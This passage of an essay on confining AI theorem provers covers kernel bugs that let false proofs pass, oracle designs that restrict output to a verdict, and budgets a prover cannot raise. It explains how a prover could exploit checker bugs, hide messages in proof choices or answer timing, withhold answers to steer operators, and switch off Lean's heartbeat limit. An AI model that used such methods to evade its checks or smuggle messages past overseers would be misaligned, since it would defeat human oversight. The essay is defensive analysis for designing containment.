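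The argument works well for honest mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof with an honest mistake has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug in each kernel. If the bugs are unrelated, the chance of triggering both is one in a trillion.

A second kernel helps less against a search for proofs that pass. Such a search can succeed if each kernel has a bug it can find and one proof can use both. If each kernel independently has a one-in-ten chance of containing such a bug in a given month, both do in one month out of a hundred. The second kernel therefore reduces the risk by a factor of ten, compared with a million for honest mistakes. The Collatz disproof confirms that a single proof can exploit two unrelated bugs.

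Even the factor of ten holds only if the kernels fail independently. Another checker, lean4lean, is a translation of Lean's official kernel into Lean itself, and according to Lean's page on it, it probably shares some of the original's bugs. It did share the Collatz bug, so running it as a second check would not have helped.

Kernels that share no code can still fail together if the same tools expose their bugs at about the same time. Kumar believes the timing of the two reports was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs of this kind. If Breitner is right, bugs in several checkers may all come to light within a few months, which is bad for anyone relying on the checkers not to have known bugs at the same time.

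Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach doesn't solve this problem, because both kernels are public software. An agent with a shell could write or obtain copies in its own container and test false proofs on them until one passed both.

De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. That seems right. The Lean project now keeps the July bug as a standing test for checkers, and Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all pass it. Operators can similarly store the exported text of every proof they accept and recheck the whole collection whenever a kernel receives a fix.

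### What an accepted proof establishes

If Comparator's assumptions hold, an accepted solution proves exactly the statement in the challenge, from the permitted axioms. That statement may still differ from what the challenge's author meant. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) includes this caveat when reporting that a model settled nine open conjectures, even though the accompanying Lean proofs have no gaps and use only the three standard axioms.

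Mismatches are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems counting repeats. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with machine-checked proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or a set of contradictory assumptions. Many faults come from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning without causing an error.

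Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements that had proven defects and were impossible to prove, and neither prover solved any. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Other mistakes make a problem too easy. Aristotle settled one of Erdős's problems in a weaker form than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the program found a trivial proof.

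Some problems also leave a blank for the prover to fill in, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. A prover can fill it with the conjecture itself and then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a further check of the answer, possibly by a person. The benchmarks from Epoch AI avoid this by requiring a proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

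Someone other than the prover therefore has to write the challenge, or at least read it. Böving said that generating challenges automatically from an untrusted source, such as an AI, is an easy trap to fall into. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, reviewed every statement that software had translated for the Erdős benchmark. Such reviews take time and skill, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Rute still expected many challenges to contain mistakes, and noted that people often want to judge a proof when nobody has written a challenge beforehand.

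An accepted proof may also be unsafe to open. Comparator's sandbox protects only the machine that checks the proof, and only during the check. A mathematician who later loads the same file in an editor runs its tactics again, with access to everything in their account. In the discussion of Hanson's false proof, Vlad Tsyrklevich worried about this more than about false theorems, because reading a Lean proof properly means running a stranger's code. Even people who run only trusted code are exposed if an attacker compromises someone whose code they trust. Böving thought that editors might eventually offer their own sandbox.

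This affects what a prover that is meant to be inert should be allowed to output. If it outputs a Lean source file, code in the file can act on a reader's computer long after the run has ended. The exported text contains the same proof without any tactics to run. Operators who don't need to share the argument can release only the verdict.

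## How much is allowed out: one bit or a whole proof

Once a checker has accepted a proof, the operators must decide how much of it to release. They can publish the Lean file, a plain-text version of the proof, or only the verdict. A proof gives mathematicians an argument to learn from, but it also contains thousands of small choices that the prover made, whereas a verdict contains almost none.

### The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle

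The most restrictive design comes from *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue by Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the usual system of axioms for mathematics, and an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In the dialogue, Alice keeps tightening the restrictions on such an AI, and Bob keeps looking for ways around them.

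Bob first worries that the AI will do more than answer questions if its builders get its goals wrong. Alice moves it to a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob replies that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the currents in the AI's transistors. Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware. Bob says the AI can still manipulate whoever reads its answers, and could work out a lot about people from its own code. Alice cuts each answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives.

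Alice would use those bits to ask which of two policies is better for getting the world safely past the dangers of AI. But nobody can check the answer, and Bob thinks the AI might use it to steer people towards building a hostile successor. So Alice restricts the questions too. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI sends a proof to a verifier. The verifier outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys it.

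Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work", but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that such a box could have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but he says his own field, the theory of safe AI, would have gained a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems.

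Whether the box is useless depends on what it is for. Yudkowsky wants an AI that can stop other people's AIs from causing a disaster. *Relevant limited AI*, a companion page, says that nobody has a plan for saving the world with a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable. It adds that agreeing to build only provability oracles wouldn't help, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to keep such an agreement. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* makes the same complaint about weak systems in general, using the example of a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't stop a careless laboratory from causing a disaster six months later.

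That objection seems right for a plan for the whole world, but it is a poor one against a tool for mathematicians, who would be delighted to advance their field by decades.

### Problems with answers that are quick to check

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* extends the same design from theorems to every problem in the class NP, roughly those where a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer if given the right evidence. For example, finding a timetable that satisfies a thousand constraints may take years, but checking one takes moments. The AI gives its evidence, called a certificate, to a checker, which reports only whether it is valid. One commenter on Arbital's copy of the dialogue, *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, notes that the original box is already about as powerful as a good program for solving logical constraints.

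The operators learn very little when the checker returns "no", since the answer may really be no, or the AI may have failed or refused to help. Releasing the certificate is also risky, because when several are valid, the AI chooses which one people see.

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) proposes a way to get a whole proof out of an AI without letting it choose which one. The operators ask a fresh copy of the AI whether it can find a proof of length 1, then ask another copy about length 2, and so on until one succeeds. They then ask whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0, or with 1, and extend it one digit at a time. Every "yes" requires a real proof. If each copy does its best, the result is the shortest proof the AI can find, and the alphabetically first of that length, so no copy has chosen it.

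Finding a proof bit by bit with yes-or-no questions takes about two questions for each bit. A faster method needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. The first 40 are used to find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which is enough because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. Another 40 are used to find how many random constraints leave only one valid proof, and the AI can then send that proof in full.

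The scheme's weakness is that a copy that could answer "yes" may stay silent. By choosing when to stay silent, the copies could steer the search towards a proof they prefer. Christiano assumed that each copy would care more about its own reward than about anything a later copy might gain. Commenters replied that copies can coordinate without communicating, since each can predict what the others will do. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

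*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes a partial remedy in which the AI must justify its "no" answers as well. In an interactive proof, the checker sends the prover a series of questions that depend on random numbers the prover can't see. A false claim is then very likely to fail, even when true claims of that kind have no short certificate. In principle this covers any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, including whether a shorter proof exists. Nobody knows how much extra work the prover would have to do.

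The AI can still refuse to answer. It might withhold some answers to make its users abandon one plan for another, which the post calls a potentially fatal obstacle. The post suggests comparing several AIs or committing in advance to a sequence of questions. A list of open conjectures is already such a sequence, so mathematicians can commit in advance much more easily than someone trying to save the world.

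One commenter objected that a single bit isn't much use for engineering either, since learning that a design for a nanotechnology system exists doesn't tell anyone how to build it. The post's author replied that repeated questions to the interactive version could extract the whole design. That answers the objection in theory, but people would first have to specify the device mathematically, and the author admits in the post that nobody has such a specification for most questions that matter.

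### Counting the bits

One bit can distinguish two possible messages, and each further bit doubles that number. Suppose the operators run a prover on 4,000 problems.

| What they release | The most it can carry |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no verdict on each problem | 4,000 bits |
| "Proved", "disproved" or "no answer" for each | 4,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6,340 bits |
| One proof, one megabyte long | 8 million bits |

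Four thousand bits can encode 500 characters of plain text, about a short paragraph. A one-megabyte proof can carry more than 1,200 times as much information as the three-way verdicts on all 4,000 problems.

These are upper limits, and the prover controls far less of the verdicts than they suggest. Suppose it can settle 400 of the problems. For each of those, it can submit its proof or withhold it. If the checker is sound, the other 3,600 come back with no answer whatever the prover does. So the prover controls at most 400 bits, and it can use them to send a message only by giving up theorems it could have proved.

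A proof can carry much more extra information than a one-bit answer. If it has ten lemmas and none depends on another, the prover can put them in 3,628,800 different orders, which is enough to carry almost 22 bits without changing the mathematics. The prover has even more freedom in choosing the names and comments in a Lean file. Most of the 8 million bits in a real proof are needed to make the argument valid, but nobody has a good way to measure how many are left over.

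Short messages that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, study an oracle that must choose from a list of answers its operators believe to be safe, such as every message below some length. They pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and has the goal of escaping. Suppose any 5-bit message is safe, and the operators have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is on the safe list, but the full answer may not be. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the operators to judge and reward each answer before asking the next question, and want each oracle's objective to concern only its current answer.

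Theorem proving fits these conditions unusually well. A checker can judge a proof immediately, whereas a forecast of share prices can't be judged until the market has moved. Announcing a theorem also has no effect on whether it is true, while announcing a forecast can make it come true. The exception is again when the system returns no proof, because the checker then has nothing to judge.

### The time of the answer

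A one-bit verdict carries more than one bit if people can see when it arrived. For a 72-hour attempt, a finishing time recorded to the second can carry almost 18 bits. Over 4,000 problems, that comes to about 72,000 bits, or 18 times as much as the yes-or-no verdicts. An operator who discards every proof closes the widest channel but leaves the timing channel open if they publish a log of finishing times.

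The remedy is to release answers at a fixed time. Christiano's filter accepts proofs for exactly ten minutes and only then reports, whether the AI finished in one minute or not at all. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* has the same rule and counts a late answer as a refusal. For a long list of problems, the operators can hold all the verdicts until the last attempt ends, then publish them in the list's original order.

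This requires some waiting, which hardly matters for a conjecture open for fifty years. It may also cost money. If the machine shuts down as soon as it finds a proof, the bill shows roughly when that happened. A bill itemised to the cent for a $300 attempt has 30,000 possible values, so it can carry almost 15 bits. The operators can run every attempt for its full time, which wastes compute, or publish only a rounded total for the whole list. Publishing the total seems good enough for most purposes, but it conflicts with the wish for benchmarks that report what each success cost.

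### What mathematicians lose

A verdict tells mathematicians only that a theorem is true. In the comments on Christiano's post, someone asked what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would let people do that they couldn't do by assuming it. Another commenter answered with examples from other proofs. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem made so much progress on the broader modularity conjecture that others proved it in full a few years later. The proof of the Poincaré conjecture improved the general methods for handling singularities in a process called Ricci flow. Hardly anyone needed to know that Fermat's equation has no solutions, so Wiles's proof was valuable mainly for its methods.

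People can't always learn much from a machine proof, though. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Wolfram discusses a machine-found proof and doubts that people will ever find a higher-level story that leads them through it. At 40 characters a line, the 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis come to more than 5 billion bits. Keeping a proof sealed loses much less if nobody can extract an idea from it.

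Narrow output also rules out conversation. *Contest*, a post that offers $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, counts the loss of long discussions to clarify terms as a drawback of making the oracle safe. A mathematician who gets "no answer" can't ask the prover where it got stuck, and has to guess whether to add a hypothesis or drop the problem.

Alice's last suggestion in the dialogue is to let the AI propose theorems as well as prove them. It might outline a design for a safe AI and prove something about it. Bob thinks this would defeat the purpose of the restrictions, because a design can satisfy its theorem and still contain a trap that nobody thought to rule out. The bit count supports his objection, since picking one item from a list of 4,000 takes about 12 bits, while a 200-character statement written by the AI can carry up to 1,600. The AI would also influence what people work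 on next, which the bit count doesn't measure.

Bob wouldn't be satisfied with the seemingly sensible compromise of letting the prover mark a few items on a list that people have written, because people in his field don't yet know what to put on the list.

### Between a verdict and a proof

Operators who want the argument can have a trusted program rewrite it before anyone reads it. The program can delete comments, rename every variable by a fixed rule, put the lemmas in a standard order and export the result as text. This takes very little compute and removes the easiest places to hide a message, but the AI could still encode a message in its choice of argument and lemmas. The program could also replace every use of a lemma with the lemma's proof, but this can make the whole proof astronomically long and removes the structure that a reader would want.

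*How to safely use an optimizer* limits the prover's remaining choice of proof by adding a random constraint. Suppose a theorem has a trillion valid proofs, of which a thousand contain something harmful. The operators randomly pick a rule that only one proof in a million satisfies, and reject any proof that breaks it. The chance that any harmful proof survives is at most 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%, while about a million valid proofs remain. If the prover then finds nothing, the operators must not simply relax the rule, because the prover may be withholding a proof to get a weaker rule.

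For proofs, the difficulty is the assumption that harmful ones are rare. If a prover can put the same message in a million trivial variations of a proof, for example by changing variable names, one of them will probably satisfy the rule. So the rewriting has to come first. But once it has removed the trivial variations, the prover may have to find about a million genuinely different proofs before one passes, which might be feasible for an easy lemma but not for a theorem that takes 15 hours to prove once.

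A commenter on the post doubted that shrinking the choice is enough, since even one bit can matter. In their example, an AI plans a cancer research project and makes one biased decision, choosing a database that is often left with a default password, and the AI's own weights then leak. Another commenter replied that the AI would need to control that particular decision, whereas a random constraint might leave it with two complete plans that don't differ in any useful way. The reply is correct about the mathematics, but the example is a good reason not to treat a low bit count as proof of safety. The example applies more strongly to plans that people carry out than to proofs that they read.

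Operators can also release the verdict and seal the proof where only checkers can open it. The main advantage over destroying proofs with thermite is that operators can recheck them if they find a kernel bug like the one behind the false Collatz disproof. If they had destroyed the proofs, they couldn't tell which of the faulty checker's verdicts were wrong. The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the operators, who would face a great deal of pressure to open a sealed proof of a famous conjecture.

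Human review is the usual practice, and it is probably adequate for today's provers. A reviewer can notice a strange comment or a pointless detour, and can rewrite the argument in ordinary mathematical language, which destroys most hidden messages. But the reviewer is also the first person the proof could influence. Christiano worried that a valid proof might contain an encoded threat, and *AGI Ruin* argues that a much smarter AI could probably escape through any output that people look at. There is no evidence that a current prover can do anything like this through a formal proof. Length is a more immediate problem, because even proofs much shorter than 17 million lines are too long for people to review.

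For an ordinary prover, it makes sense to release a rewritten text proof and keep the original sealed for rechecking. If the operators have serious reason to distrust the prover, releasing only a verdict, at a fixed time, is much safer, though they will learn less.

### When the correct answer matters

These measures limit what the prover can choose to communicate, but not the consequences of a true answer. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at both companies, while separately testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. They don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public.

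The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement names no algorithms, so the public learned little more than that weaknesses exist. Even so, both companies brought forward their own systems' move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. None of this required a model to escape or deceive anyone, so an inert prover could have had the same effect.

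Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish the details without putting anyone at risk.

The two July results also differ in how well a sealed checker could verify them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys. A checker could do that inside the sealed environment and release one bit, telling the operators that the scheme was broken but not how. The AES result is a subtler speedup. A Lean proof could help confirm it, but an expert would have to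 check that the theorem correctly expressed the claim.

Releasing only the verdict warns defenders without giving attackers a method. But attackers also learn from it that a search is likely to succeed, which may be the most valuable thing they could learn. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, keeping the method secret only gives defenders time to replace the vulnerable systems.

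Operators can leave a question about a widely used cipher off the list, or decide before the run who will see the answer. They can't always recognise such a question, since a conjecture in pure number theory may imply a faster way of breaking codes. Keeping the proof sealed then at least gives them time to work out what the theorem implies before anyone else has the method.

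## Search budgets the model cannot change

A prover that releases only one bit may still have used a large amount of compute to find it. A search budget is meant to prevent that, and how well it works depends on who can change the limit and where compute use is counted.

### What to count

Companies charge for language models by the token, a fragment of text usually a few letters long, so tokens and money are the natural units for a general-purpose agent's budget. A tree search counts search steps, an operating system can measure time and memory, and Lean has its own unit, the heartbeat.

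| Unit | Who normally sets the limit | Where the counting happens | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The operator | The harness or the model company's server | Work by programs the model starts |
| Money | The operator | The harness, using a list of prices | Mistakes and changes in the prices |
| Clock time | The operator | The harness | How many processors are busy |
| Processor time | The operator | The host's Linux kernel | Time a program spends waiting |
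| Memory | The operator | The host's Linux kernel | How long the run lasts |
| Search steps | The engineers who wrote the search | The search program | Differences in the cost of a step |
| Heartbeats | Whoever writes the Lean file | Lean, while it runs that file | Work on other threads |

A cap on one resource can leave another unlimited. An agent can write a script in a few hundred tokens that then searches for a counterexample for three days, and little of that search would count toward a token cap. A time limit would eventually stop the script, but until then the agent could run as many copies as the machine can hold. Epoch AI's two benchmarks combine a spending cap with a 72-hour limit. Adamczewski reports that runs on the OEIS conjectures typically reached the spending cap first.

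### Lean's heartbeats

Lean has a built-in limit called maxHeartbeats. Replying to Dorais (2021) in *Heartbeats*, Leonardo de Moura said that it counts small memory allocations, in thousands. The default limit of 200,000 therefore allows about 200 million allocations. The Lean Language Reference's *Timing* explains that heartbeats make timeouts more consistent across different hardware. A proof that stays within the limit on a fast workstation should also do so on an old laptop, where it might exceed a limit set in seconds.

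`maxHeartbeats` is nearly useless as a budget for an untrusted prover, because the prover writes the file that sets it. The line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0` switches the limit off. Dorais did this while converting old code, to get it working before making it efficient. When a proof hits the limit, Lean's error message includes instructions for raising it.

Even if a file doesn't change the setting, its total budget isn't fixed. De Moura explained that the counter restarts before each command, so splitting a long proof into lemmas helps, and a file with a thousand lemmas gets a thousand separate allowances. The counter also covers only one thread, and Miller (2023) warned that it may be unreliable when Lean does some of the work on another. Lean's library also includes a function that adjusts the counter. The function has legitimate uses, such as giving extra weight to code that does a lot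 of work without allocating much memory, but any code that runs during elaboration can call it.

Mathlib does discourage careless use of the option. In *What happened to `set_option maxHeartbeats` in v4.25.0?*, Nick_adfor (2025) tried to raise the limit for a whole file and got a message from Mathlib's style checker that each theorem needed its own setting, with a comment giving the reason. The message also included instructions for turning the style checker off, and Eric Wieser pointed out that the message was only a warning.

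Operators can't rely on a setting outside the file either. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, Robert (2025) set the limit to 1 million on the command line and 1 billion inside the file, but Lean still stopped at 200,000. Jovan Gerbscheid wondered whether something had divided the limit by five, which would fit the command-line figure, but the discussion ended without an answer. The mistake made the limit stricter than intended here, but it could presumably have made it looser.

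Heartbeats are also a poor guide to memory use. Siddhartha Gadgil, who was trying to keep a hard elaboration task from using up a computer's memory, asked whether 10 kilobytes per heartbeat was a reasonable rule. De Moura said it depended on the program. A loop that keeps allocating and freeing memory uses many heartbeats and little memory, while a program that creates a few enormous arrays uses few heartbeats and a lot of memory.

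All this is fine for the limit's purpose, which is to help a mathematician notice that a proof is running badly. It can also help a prover, because a tactic that fails early leaves more of the budget for others. The prover can set this limit freely, as long as it cannot change a separate limit the operators set outside Lean.

### Limits in the operating system

Linux can enforce a limit that a program cannot lift. The Linux manual's *getrlimit(2)* describes two limits on each resource for every process (a running program). The soft limit is the one in force, and the process can set it to any value up to the hard limit. An ordinary process can lower its hard limit but cannot raise it. When a process reaches its soft limit on processor time, the kernel sends it a signal, which the process can catch and ignore. If the process reaches the hard limit, the kernel kills it.

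If a Lean file switches off its heartbeat limit but the process running it has a hard limit of ten minutes, the process still gets only ten minutes. The file can't change this, because the Linux kernel counts the time and the file's code doesn't run in the kernel.

The limits apply to each process separately, and a new process inherits the limit but starts its own count. A program with ten minutes that starts twenty others can use 210 minutes altogether. To prevent this, the harness can put all of the run's processes in one control group, which adds up their processor time, and stop the group when the total reaches the cap. A process with administrative rights can raise its own limits, which is another reason to run the prover without those rights. A program uses no processor time while it waits, so the run also needs a limit on elapsed time.

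According to the Linux manual, for compatibility reasons Linux returns no error when an attempt to set the processor-time limit fails. A harness should therefore read the limit back before it starts the prover.

### Timeouts chosen by the sender

A prover can still control a limit that is enforced outside Lean. AXLE, a Lean checking service from Axiom Math, runs Comparator on users' proofs. Each request can set a time limit, which is 120 seconds by default, and a memory limit. The documentation gives no maximum for either, although the service may well have one.

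Letting the request set the checker's timeout is convenient for a mathematician with a slow proof, but if the prover writes the request, it can set the time limit for its own check. Checking involves elaboration, which runs the prover's code, so a long timeout would give that code extra processor time on a machine that the prover's budget may not cover.

One simple remedy is for the harness to set the limits and the prover to supply only the proof. Another is for the service to cap the limits that the prover submits, though the prover can still set a time limit below the cap.

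### The wrong price list

The Erdős benchmark, from September 2026, had a meter that the agents couldn't alter, but it still let them overspend. Each model had one attempt, capped at $300, at each of 68 conjectures that Bloom had chosen from 652 open problems on his website. The only two successes, both by GPT-6 Astra, cost $218 and $247.

Because OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, a pre-release version, the harness calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices turned out to be about twice as high, so attempts that the harness stopped at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572.

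Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the scores afterwards by recalculating the cost of every attempt from its token count and accepting only solutions that had cost $300 or less at the real prices. This removed one result, a $405 disproof that answered Erdős's problem 1. The problem asks how large the largest number in a set of whole numbers must be if every selection from the set has a different sum. Erdős dated it to 1931, and it was probably the oldest of his problems still open.

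Adamczewski and Bloom reason that any attempt that failed with too much money would also have failed with the right amount. That is nearly true, but the agents could check their remaining budget, and the tool they used to do so also relied on the wrong prices. When an agent had actually spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 remaining. An agent that had known how little it had left might have hurried, or dropped one approach sooner. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this but judged that keeping the run was better than discarding it.

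The correction is probably good enough for a benchmark, but it comes too late for confinement, because nobody can take back compute that a prover has already used. About 65 attempts ran to the mistaken limit, costing about $36,000 in total at real prices. At $300 each, they would have cost $19,500. These runs failed the second test of inertness, even though the model did only what it was allowed to do.

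A cap in tokens would have avoided the error, since the harness counted tokens correctly and only the conversion to dollars was wrong. A money cap also allows more tokens whenever a company cuts its prices. Money is still the better unit for comparing models, because one model's tokens may cost far more than another's. Operators can enforce the limit in tokens and report the result in dollars. The 72-hour limit didn't depend on prices, so it would have stopped the attempts however wrong the price list was.

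### What a cap costs in theorems

A tighter budget means fewer proofs. Adamczewski recorded how much each model had spent on a conjecture when it settled it, and used this to estimate how many it would have settled under a lower cap. On the OEIS conjectures, the solve rate rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. If a model's rate at $200 is R, its rate at a lower cap of x dollars is roughly

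R − 10 · log₁₀(200/x)

The best score with a $200 cap was 44%. With a $100 cap it would be about three points lower, and with a $20 cap it would be about 34%.

The estimate may overstate the loss from a lower cap, because the agents were told their budgets. An agent with $200 may spend the first $20 reading around the problem, while one with only $20 might attempt a proof immediately.

Most of the money is spent on conjectures the model never settles. Suppose the model settles 44 of 100 conjectures with a cap of $200 each and would have settled 34 with a cap of $20. Raising the cap adds $180 to the cost of each of the 56 unsettled conjectures, or $10,080, to gain ten theorems. Each extra theorem therefore costs more than $1,000. An operator who mainly wants many proofs for little money would choose a low cap anyway, so they give up nothing by setting one for safety.

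Harder problems are less forgiving. After the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom ran more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all the attempts, including the original ones, it settled five conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
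| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

For problem 126, a cap of $250 would have allowed all four successes, while a cap of $150 would have allowed none. The smooth curve on the OEIS conjectures is an average over many problems, but a single problem can have a threshold below which the money is spent without result. A cap of $20 would have produced no successes on this list. Nobody knows the threshold of an open problem in advance, so an operator who wants one particular theorem can't tell whether a given cap will prevent the model from proving it.

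### Why a cap on each attempt is not a cap in total

The extra attempts also show that a cap on one attempt is a poor guide to total spending. All the attempts together used over $220,000 of compute and produced the five solutions. Much of that money was spent on conjectures that stayed open. GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of these, with between two and five attempts at each.

Repeated attempts can substitute for a larger budget, even when the cap on each attempt stays the same. Problems 548 and 571 were each solved in one attempt out of three. If the true chance of solving a problem is one in three per attempt, and the attempts are independent, three attempts have a 70% chance of solving it and ten have a 98% chance. If the prover can also carry its work over from one attempt to the next, the cap hardly limits it.

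Attempts can also run in parallel. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used 10,000 agents for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. Under the Erdős benchmark's limit of 72 hours per agent, the same 10,000 agents could still have done 720,000 hours of work.

A total budget therefore needs a meter outside the individual attempts that adds up everything the project uses, including work by subagents and failed attempts. The prover must also be unable to start a new attempt itself. A prepaid account with the model's provider is a crude version of such a meter, because the server refuses further requests when the credit runs out. The account limits only use of the model, so the operators also need to fix the number of machines available for Lean and everything else the agents run.

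Per-attempt caps are still useful because they stop one runaway search from using up the whole budget and make results comparable. But "$300 per problem" does not measure how much compute a company has put into mathematics.

### Letting the prover decide how to spend

Some people doubt that a restricted system can stay competitive. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considers a proposal to build only tool AIs, which answer questions and take no actions, and argues that agents will beat them. One economic reason he gives is that people want a job done rather than advice on how to do it, and a person who has to approve each step soon becomes the slowest part of the process.

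The other reason, which bears more directly on budgets, is that systems perform better when they choose their own computations. A clinical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs a fraction of the patients of a trial of fixed size. Neural networks do better when they can look again at the confusing part of an image, choose which examples to learn from or decide how long to keep working. Gwern also argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always choose not to act, although it needs enough experience to learn when acting helps.

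AlphaProof's search spends more time on branches that look promising, and it would work very badly if it gave every tactic equal time. An agent that can drop a bad idea after an hour will prove more than one that must follow a fixed schedule.

But choosing how to use a budget is different from choosing its size. Gwern's own example is a network that puts more effort into the hard parts of a problem "within a given computational budget". A footnote adds that a network trained only to reduce its errors would spend as long as possible on everything, so its designers penalize it for each step. The right penalty, Gwern suggests, depends on the price of processors and on how much people value the answers. The operators are better placed than the network to judge both.

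Operators could give a prover much more freedom without raising the total budget. With $20,000 for 100 conjectures, they might allow $200 for each. Or they could let the prover divide the money, so that it could stop work on hopeless cases after $10 and spend $1,384 on something like the second disproof of Erdős's problem 1. It would probably settle more conjectures this way, but the operators would have to treat the whole list as one run, since the prover would need a record of what it had spent and where it had made progress.

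Gwern's argument still holds in two respects. First, total spending still matters. If spending ten times as much settles ten more of every hundred conjectures, a company that accepts a low limit will fall behind one that doesn't, and the people in charge will want to raise it. A meter that keeps the prover from raising the limit can't stop the prover's owners from doing so.

Second, a prover that manages its own effort has to learn the value of extra compute, so it meets the representation condition from the earlier model of when a prover gains by taking more. In a passage Gwern quotes, Bostrom imagines a search sophisticated enough to plan its use of computing resources, and writes that such a plan might begin by acquiring more of them. The tool that reports the remaining budget helps an agent pace itself, but it also shows the agent exactly what it is short of. That tradeoff seems acceptable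 only if none of the agent's actions can change the limit.

### The halting problem and the limits of prediction

A fixed limit also affects an argument that no containment of a very capable AI can be guaranteed. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base it on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Turing proved that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. The argument has four steps:

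1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes on I.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. Since no procedure can do that in every case, Harm cannot exist.

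Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program. They define containing it as stopping it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and letting it act otherwise. Containment therefore requires computing Harm, so they conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence.

The proof is correct, but its definition of containment is strict. A strategy has to permit everything harmless, so switching the machine off or never letting it act doesn't count. The proof also assumes that running T does no damage because T is isolated from the outside world, and that isolation is what a sealed environment tries to provide.

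*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER suggests that an AI could be designed not to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected such restrictions as useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, but a theorem prover doesn't have to solve those problems.

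This objection works well for a prover that chooses from a finite set of proof steps. It is much weaker for an agent with a shell, because such an agent works by writing and running new programs.

A time limit helps with both. Suppose the program in step 2 can run T for at most a million steps before the machine stops it. Harm's verdict now shows only whether T finishes within a million steps. Anyone can check that by running T in isolation for that long, so the contradiction disappears.

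Operators can enforce a step limit without working out whether a program would ever stop by itself. Alfonseca and colleagues mention two very small programs. One is a machine with five internal states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and the other has six states and stops only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴. Under a limit of 100 million steps, the first finishes and the meter cuts off the second.

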